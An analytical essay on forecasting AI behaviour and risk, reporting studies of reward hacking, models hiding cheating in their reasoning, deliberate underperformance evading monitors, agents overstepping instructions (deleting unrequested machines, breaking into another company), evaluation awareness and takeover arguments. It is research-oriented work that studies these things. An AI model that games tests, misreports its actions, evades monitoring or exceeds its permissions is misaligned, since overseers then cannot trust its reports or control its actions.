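They reply that the forecaster doesn't need to know the goal, since almost any goal leads to the same harm. Most goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and humans are using some of both. Humans might also switch the AI off or build a rival to it. And unless the goal specifically concerns human welfare, keeping people alive is unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve it. They conclude that a superintelligence would remove humans whether its goal was to prove theorems or to make something nobody has thought of.

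Even if nearly all possible goals would lead to human extinction, it doesn't follow that a trained system would probably have one of them, because training does not pick a goal at random, the way a lottery picks a ticket. Suppose that only one possible goal in a million is safe. If every goal were equally likely, the chance of a safe one would be one in a million. But if training made each safe goal a million times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance would be about 50%. Judging the risk therefore also requires an estimate of how strongly training favours some goals over others, and nobody has measured that.

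segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a similar point with an example from evolution. A protein that detects green light is long, and it would be extremely unlikely to form from scratch. But it is easy to get from a protein that detects red light, because only a few parts have to change. Neural networks themselves are another example. Of all the functions that fit a network's training data, the great majority would do no better than chance on new data, yet trained networks often do well on it.

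Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to this too. They don't claim that training draws goals at random. Their main comparison is with evolution, which selected very strongly for reproduction for billions of years and still produced people who use birth control. They also think that a goal close to the intended one would still be fatal if a superintelligence pursued it with full force. The disagreement is therefore about how close training gets to the intended goal and how close it has to get. Both are questions about how training works, and so far the two sides answer them mostly with analogies.

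Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have an interest here, since they say critics accuse their work of endangering the world. But Quirk, who wants companies to stop building superintelligence, also finds this part of the case less convincing than the rest. He agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would decide to.

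The premise about capability is easier to defend. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position that Stockfish evaluates as winning for White, though a person can easily see that it is a draw. Such blind spots rarely matter in practice. In 2020, another program, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. An AI could likewise misjudge some things and still win a conflict with people.

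Chess is an unusually favourable case, however, because both players can see the whole board and nothing outside it affects the game. In many real systems, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until prediction becomes impossible. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that intelligence is much less useful in such chaotic systems, though a superintelligence could still predict their statistics better than people can. Chaos limits what an AI could plan in detail, but this doesn't show that people would be safe, because they face the same chaos with less ability to predict.

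### What observed behaviour can rule out

A forecaster could try to infer an AI's goal from its behaviour and then predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out the limits of this approach mathematically, under assumptions that favour the forecaster. It assumes that the AI has an internal model of how the world works and always takes the decision that is best according to that model. It also assumes that this internal model is correct about the effects of each decision in the setting where people have observed the AI, and that the forecaster knows what the AI is trying to maximise.

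Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new setting if an observer can rule out at least one decision. To rule a decision out, the observer must show that it would be inferior under every internal model that fits the observations. An AI is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Recovery also depends on whether a patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. Among the observed patients, 40% are at level 1, and the AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that puts everyone at level 1. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen:

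| Situation | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Everyone at level 1, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Everyone at level 1, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The two models give the same outcomes for the observed patients but different outcomes for what would have happened to the patients at level 0 if their blood pressure had been at level 1, which nobody has seen. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose, even though the AI has behaved perfectly so far and its goal is known.

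The first theorem in the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the new setting fixes a variable at a known value. The condition is simplest when the AI knows nothing else about the patient. All the patients at level 1 recovered with B, and they make up 40% of the total. After the drug has changed their blood pressure, the other 60% might all recover with B, or none of them might, so the recovery rate with B is between 40% and 100%. With A, half of the patients at level 1 recovered, or 20% of the total, so the rate is between 20% and 80%. The observer can't rule out A, because the lowest possible rate for B (40%) would have to be higher than the highest possible rate for A (80%).

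In symbols, let *P*(1) be the share of observed patients at level 1, and let *P*(1, recovery) be the share who were at level 1 and recovered with a given treatment. The observer can rule out A if and only if

*P*(1, recovery with B) > *P*(1, recovery with A) + 1 − *P*(1).

The term 1 − *P*(1) is the share of patients about whom the observer has no relevant evidence. If 90% of the observed patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates, the range for B would have been 90% to 100% and the range for A 45% to 55%, so the AI would certainly choose B. At these rates, the observer can predict the choice if more than two-thirds of the observed patients are at level 1. An AI's past behaviour helps predict what it will do in a new setting to the extent that it has already met the same conditions.

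Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows that something has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any decision, whatever the AI did before. Partial information about the change helps, as does watching the AI in several settings. But in their example, an observer who knows that 90% of new patients will be at level 1 still cannot rule out either treatment if the mechanism behind the change is unknown.

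Prediction is harder still when the AI's goal is unknown. The AI might have learned to pursue something other than recovery that was usually present when patients recovered. An observer who knows nothing about how closely the two are related can't infer anything from past behaviour about the AI's decisions in the new setting. Assuming a close relation lets the observer infer something, though less than if the goal were known. This is the mathematical version of the problem with the chess analogy, which is that the rules of chess determine what both players want, while an AI's goal may be unknown.

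These theorems limit what an observer can prove, but a forecast can be useful without being provable. The two internal models in the example need not be equally likely. A doctor who knew how the treatments work might give the first a probability of 95% and expect the AI to choose B. The theorems rule out guarantees based on behaviour alone, so neither a developer nor a critic can deduce from an AI's behaviour in tests whether it will be safe or dangerous in circumstances it has never met.

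### Looking inside the model

The two versions of the medical AI behave identically with every observed patient, so an observer would need other evidence, such as the AI's internal calculations, to tell them apart. Bellot and colleagues show that even limited knowledge of the structure of an AI's internal model narrows the range of decisions it might make.

Interpretability researchers have found readable structure inside language models. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of places and historical figures to Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the numbers passing through the network. A simple formula fitted to those numbers could estimate where a place was on the map or when a person had lived. Bellot and colleagues cite this as evidence that language models contain something like a model of the world. But the result shows only that the information is present,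 not how the model uses it to generate text.

An interpretability finding counts as a forecast only if it leads to a claim about behaviour that nobody has yet observed. A few findings have done this. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI and Google mapped the features that an image classifier used to tell frying pans from woks. The map suggested that the classifier treated noodles as a sign of a wok. To test this, the researchers pasted noodles into the corner of frying pan pictures, which fooled the classifier 45% of the time.

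In a more elaborate case published in 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that internal activity corresponding to the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, which did end in "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The activity therefore predicted the final word several words ahead and helped to cause it. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

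Researchers have also tested whether they can find a hidden aim. In another study from 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its responses, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This was a blind test with a known answer, which is rare in the field. But the teams knew there was something to find. The successful ones also used several kinds of evidence, including the training data, so interpretability was only part of the reason they succeeded.

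Researchers have used interpretability to predict behaviour before anyone observed it, but the predictions were about a mislabelled picture or the end of a line of verse. None of them comes close to forecasting how often a frontier model will misbehave in a month of use. Researchers could attempt such a forecast by examining a model's internals before its release and recording which unwanted behaviours they expect and how often. After doing this for enough models, they would know the method's usual error and whether it beats a persistence forecast.

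### Reading what the model writes to itself

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this reasoning is much easier to read than their weights. In 2025, OpenAI used one model to monitor the reasoning of another that was learning to program. The model in training sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote that it intended to do so. The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

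A plan may appear in a model's written reasoning only moments before the model acts on it, but that can be long enough to stop the action. Written reasoning also omits some of what influences a model's answers. In 2025, Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned using them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is therefore some evidence that a model is behaving well, but not proof.

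Training can make the reasoning even less informative. When OpenAI penalised its programming model for writing about cheating, the model went on cheating but wrote about it less. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is a serious problem for forecasting. A monitor that catches 90% of deliberate misbehaviour in one model may catch a smaller share in a successor whose reasoning reveals less, so warnings could become rarer even as misbehaviour became more common.

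### Predicting loss of control from its precursors

Forecasters can also measure the conditions that a failure would require, without knowing how the model produces them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for cases where an AI system escapes effective human control. It draws on theories of crime, which explain harmful conduct as the result of motive, ability and weak control combined.

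Their framework divides the risk into three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They break these down into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, hacking skill and deception, and measure them with 29 sets of tests. Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the product of the three. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would get 0.11, for example. They multiply the scores because they assume all three conditions are necessary, so the overall score is zero if any one is absent.

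Across 13 models, overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. The models were much better at recognising their situation, including whether someone was monitoring them, than at acting on it. They averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for deliberately underperforming on tests. The ranking depended on more than capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in the simulations that followed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its greater tendency to evade monitoring.

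Huang and colleagues used the simulations to test whether the scores were predictive. They wrote 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 cases. In one scenario, a model short of memory could shut down a competing program and describe this as routine maintenance. A run counted as a failure only if the model carried out the harmful action and another model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84. When they compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates.

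These results are encouraging but less certain than they look. With only 13 models, a 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. That interval assumes the models are independent, but five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The same group also designed the scores and the scenarios, and built each scenario from one aspect of each factor, so a high correlation may partly be due to the two sets of tests being related.

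Some scenarios also gave the model a motive. In one, the model had instructions to save a copy of some malicious code in a hidden folder before deleting the original. Compliance is worrying, because the model has followed a harmful instruction and concealed it, but it is weak evidence that the model would develop such an aim by itself.

Huang and colleagues ran a more demanding check on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. If the score reflects real causes, reducing a high-scoring factor should reduce failures. They trained the model to correct the motives on which it scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from this model, the rate fell to 22%. This is better evidence than a correlation, though training on all five motives lowered failures just as much. The model lost less of its general ability when trained only on the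 worst ones.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework against a real loss of control, and it is hard to see how anyone safely could. Its scores also aren't probabilities, so a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance. The group could still test the framework more strictly by publishing expected failure rates for unreleased models and letting other researchers write the scenarios. If those forecasts were more accurate than a persistence forecast, which assumes that failure rates stay the same, the framework would have a record of predicting simulated failures.

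## Estimating a model's misbehaviour before release

The most direct way to predict how often a model will misbehave is to try it on many inputs and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but passing every test does not rule out rare ones. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and the model passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 passes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. At that rate, the model would fail about 3,000 times in a million conversations.

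After *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure and a way to check every response.

Tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability more firmly than an upper bound on its failures, which holds only for inputs that resemble the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that if a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do at least that much.

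The choice of test inputs can greatly change the measured rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model gave an unsafe response in about 18% of the harassment conversations in this set. The company's estimate for ordinary use, 0.056% of conversation turns, is about 300 times lower. The difficult set helps find weaknesses, but it can't show how often users will run into them.

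### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour, even if the behaviour never occurred in the small test.

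They begin by estimating the elicitation probability *p* of each test query. They convert it into a score, *s* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and puts tiny probabilities on a manageable scale. Then they take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. They fit a straight line to these ten points:

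ln(share of queries reaching *s*) = *as* + *b*.

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they set the share to 1/*n*, which gives *s* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert this score back into a probability. In the following invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the last two are forecasts:

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
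|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |

A tester who collected one response to each of the 1,000 queries would probably not see the unwanted behaviour. But the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it in about one response in eight.

Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, compares this to predicting how cold a lake is at depths that are hard to measure. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

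They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The average absolute error was under two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

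A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any responses. Real attackers, though, would accept any useful instructions. In a smaller experiment that counted all responses containing such instructions, Jones and colleagues had to collect at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would produce useful instructions more than half the time.

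The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when an attacker learns from each refusal and changes tactics, or when users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test either situation. They also extrapolated by a factor of about a thousand at most, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending a line through ten points by a factor of a million.

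### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation uses more realistic inputs, because it tests a new model on what people wrote to the previous one. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off just after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next response. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe, complained about it and asked for another, GPT-5.4 would see that exchange and write the second recipe.

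An automated auditor searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers can add to their list. For each kind, they then write instructions for a language model that grades the responses, and they do not change these instructions afterwards. Their forecast is the share of responses that the grader marks. After release, they check it by running the same grader on real responses.

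Freezing the instructions prevents a stricter grader from making the new model look worse than it is. But the forecast then predicts what the grader will mark, which may not be what a person would call misbehaviour. A grader that overlooked half of all lies would probably do so both before and after release, so the forecast could still appear accurate. Graders can also raise false alarms. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 seemed to produce more hate speech than its predecessor, but the company found that the increase came from requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow.

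Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 of them about harmful content and the rest mostly about deception. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The following rates, per 100,000 responses, are from six of the 20 categories:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
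| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the releases. The forecast for lying about tools, which includes inventing their results, was almost exactly right, even though the rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

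Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, which covers nine of the categories. Across three releases, the real rates in these categories changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult conversations 7 (54%). But three of the changes were in extremism, where no model gave an unsafe response to the difficult conversations, so that test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult conversations in 7 of 10.

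A low overall rate can hide a high rate among the people most at risk. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. If one conversation in 1,000 were about self-harm, nearly 4% of those conversations would involve an unsafe response. One remedy is to predict failures for individual inputs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that estimates whether the response to each prompt would break its rules, and rejects the prompt if so.

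### Comparison with a persistence forecast

The simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Much of this correlation comes from large and lasting differences between categories. For example, fabricated facts are far more common than praise for extremists in every model, so the old rates are enough to predict that difference. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a persistence forecast, which reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

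For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average accuracy score was also no better than the persistence forecast's, although the simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9.

This result is useful because developers most need to know about changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a persistence forecast is bound to do badly on those. A developer can see only which changes the simulation predicts. For GPT-5.4, it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. It beat the persistence forecast in four of them, and in three of the other four the rate moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. Eight cases are too few to judge the method, but they suggest that a predicted change is worth investigating but is not yet a reliable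 forecast.

Williams and colleagues think they can correct the largest errors. After release, they ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Because users' requests were the same in both cases, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from how the simulation ran the model. They calculate that the largest error would have been only about 2.5-fold if the simulation had run the model exactly as ChatGPT does. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask, but they can test the fix only by forecasting the misbehaviour of later models.

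The rates also change while people are using a model. In the median category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between models. Adjustments OpenAI made after release may explain some of this variation, but the "real rate" still depends partly on when someone measures it.

The forecasts in the table are not quite predictions made before release. OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, but these did not significantly beat either the persistence forecast or the difficult conversations. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The new forecasts clearly beat the difficult conversations, but the team later found two errors in its data, both of which had favoured the simulation, and correcting them made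 the advantage much less certain. Williams and colleagues report all of this.

OpenAI designed the method, chose the categories, built the grader and checked the results, so the evidence would be stronger if someone else repeated the test. Outsiders don't have the company's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. About 64% of the time, replaying the old conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better, which is somewhat better than chance.

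### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead because the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better than it otherwise would.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and most of these seem to have involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, so it could not tell them from real ones.

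A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of its attempts at conventional alignment tests, depending on the type of test, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was much closer to the rate in real ones.

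Realistic inputs are therefore a strong advantage of deployment simulation. But searching the model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it has noticed. OpenAI found that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra would do so on its own, but OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for the model. Future models might also learn to recognise simulated conversations, since another model wrote the earlier responses in them.

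### Unlisted behaviours and unfamiliar settings

A frozen grader counts only the kinds of misbehaviour its instructions describe. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI had no category for it. Williams and colleagues later ran their auditor on a simulation of that release, and it found the behaviour. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. They also already knew that the behaviour existed.

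GPT-5.4 was audited for new kinds of misbehaviour using real conversations. The auditor was assumed to notice anything that occurred at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs 20 times on average in samples of this size will almost always occur at least ten times, so the audit should find any new misbehaviour that occurs at least about 3 times in 100,000 conversations. It found nothing new, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below this threshold could occur almost 3,000 times a day.

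The auditor may also miss more than this assumes. OpenAI tested a different monitor, which rates the misbehaviour of coding agents inside the company from 0 to 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, staff removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4.

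Some failures are too rare for a simulation to measure. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Developers could look for rarer failures by including a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting the estimate to account for this. If risky conversations were 100 times as common in the sample as in real use, each failure in them would count for a hundredth as much. This works only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky.

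Long autonomous tasks are harder to simulate than conversations. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times to read files, change them or contact other computers. Letting an untested model do this on real systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of past responses. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

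That is good evidence that the simulated steps look realistic. But OpenAI replays the old model's work and lets the new model take over only for the final turn. In a real task, the new model would have made the earlier decisions too, and a small early mistake could change the rest of the work.

Simulation also depends on past use resembling future use, because old conversations don't contain the situations that a new tool or a new kind of customer creates. For example, replaying conversations in which the model had no browser could not have revealed calculator hacking.

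### What forecasts covered before the 2026 incidents

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened in unusual settings. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face in July. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had taken part and exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

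OpenAI had some warning that its models might overstep their instructions. Its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the model took or attempted actions that users had not asked for, though rarely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that many such observations came from deployment simulation, and that GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions more often than GPT-5.5. In one case, a user told the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped programs running on them and removed working copies of code.

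One could reasonably have predicted from results like these that agents would break more rules, but not how likely they were to attack another company. The simulation covered ordinary work and produced one response at a time, whereas the July incident involved many agents working together on a task that called for hacking. OpenAI does not appear to have published a probability for an incident like this, and a low rate of overstepping in ordinary work was little help in estimating one. The connection between the findings and the incident also looks closer in hindsight, since the same findings would have been compatible with a year without serious incidents.

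Anthropic's incidents depended on human error as well as on the models. Predicting them would have required estimating how often staff would set up a test incorrectly and what a model would do when that happened. Measuring a model's misbehaviour in correctly built tests provides neither estimate.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task, and alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. Isolation helps even against failures that nobody has predicted, if it holds.

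### Grading developers' predictions

Most developers publish test results without saying what they expect the model to do outside the tests. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes testing whether developers can make such predictions. In its main example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model and submits its test results. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer. The developer must predict whether the model will succeed at each test without running it. The regulator then runs the tests and grades the predictions.

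If the developer predicts little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then require more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release. A company could also use the procedure internally to decide how far to trust its own tests. Chan does not ask companies to publish their predictions, though publishing them would let outsiders check their accuracy.

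Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily when grading predictions. But developers could then avoid the heavier penalty by predicting that every model will be dangerous. Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well as the answers, or penalising developers who overestimate consistently. He also suggests comparing developers' predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. This comparison would serve the same purpose as a persistence forecast by showing whether detailed knowledge of the model improves the predictions.

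Chan is unsure whether the procedure is worth the effort. A developer who doubts its tests could run more of them, and if nobody can predict the results well, people would learn little from grading each company separately. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, an earlier post on the idea, raises a more serious objection. People most want to predict a treacherous turn, in which a model cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop, but it is very unclear whether someone who can predict a model's behaviour on other tasks could predict that.

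Even similar tests may not predict each other well. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, designed tests of the abilities it thought a model would need to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue its own aims. In December it published tests of scheming itself. When it compared the two sets, it found that the earlier tests were of only limited use in predicting results on the later ones. Apollo describes the analysis as less rigorous than a published paper, but few organisations have checked their own tests this way.

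OpenAI has come closest to publishing predictions and checking them against results. It publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, compared them with real use and reported its worst errors. It also published estimated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 at release, warning that some might be significantly biased. But it hasn't published a comparison with real use for GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't yet tell how accurate those estimates were.

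OpenAI's exercise also differs from Chan's proposal in that the company graded its own predictions and could run the new model on inputs much like the ones it was making predictions about. Its successes therefore show that recent conversations resemble those in the near future, but not that OpenAI understands why its model behaves as it does. Without that understanding, it is hard to predict what the model will do in settings where it hasn't been used.

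## From a model's behaviour to its effects on society

A developer that knew exactly how often a model misbehaves still wouldn't know how much harm the misbehaviour would do. Benefits are just as hard to infer. The benefit of a model that writes good code depends on whether people use it and what they do with the code.

To get from a model to its effects, a forecaster has to estimate what the model can do, how much people will use it for that purpose, how other people and institutions will respond, and how much harm or benefit results. Suppose criminals start using a voice model for telephone fraud. The figures in this example are invented:

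| Link | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What share of calls persuade someone to send money? | 1% |
| Adoption | How many calls a year will criminals make with the model? | 20 million |
| Response | What share of the payments will banks fail to stop? | 25% |
| Harm | How much does each payment cost the victim? | $2,000 |

Multiplying the four estimates gives losses of $100 million a year. If each estimate could be half or twice the true value, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction, so the losses could be anywhere from about $6 million to $1.6 billion. But the four errors are rarely all in the same direction. If they are independent and each estimate is typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of four.

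But the errors may well be related. If the model is more persuasive than expected, criminals will probably also make more calls with it, which increases the total error. Banks might respond by checking more payments, which would reduce the error. The calculation also leaves out every use nobody thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

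### Developers who expected AI to save them time

A few researchers have collected forecasts of an effect and then measured it in an experiment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one such study, run at METR, of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

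The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. AI made them slower:

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, beforehand | −38% |
| Developers, beforehand | −24% |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer, but on average they predicted a speedup when the study measured a slowdown, and their average forecasts missed by 57 or 58 percentage points. A forecast of no effect would have missed by 19 points. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

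The developers were fairly good at predicting how long their tasks would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They could tell which tasks would take longer, but they wrongly expected AI to shorten them. They still believed after the study that it had, so a survey of these developers would have wrongly shown a benefit.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about the tools and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A benchmark of short, self-contained tasks measures little of the effect of these factors. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well save time on small new projects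 or unfamiliar code.

In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true time saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

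The experts' forecasts may therefore have predicted the right direction of effect for the tools of a year later. They were still inaccurate for early 2025, the period they covered, but this shows how quickly a measured effect can go out of date. The second study also shows that adoption can make an effect harder to measure. Once people depend on a tool, few will agree to work without it, and researchers lose their comparison group.

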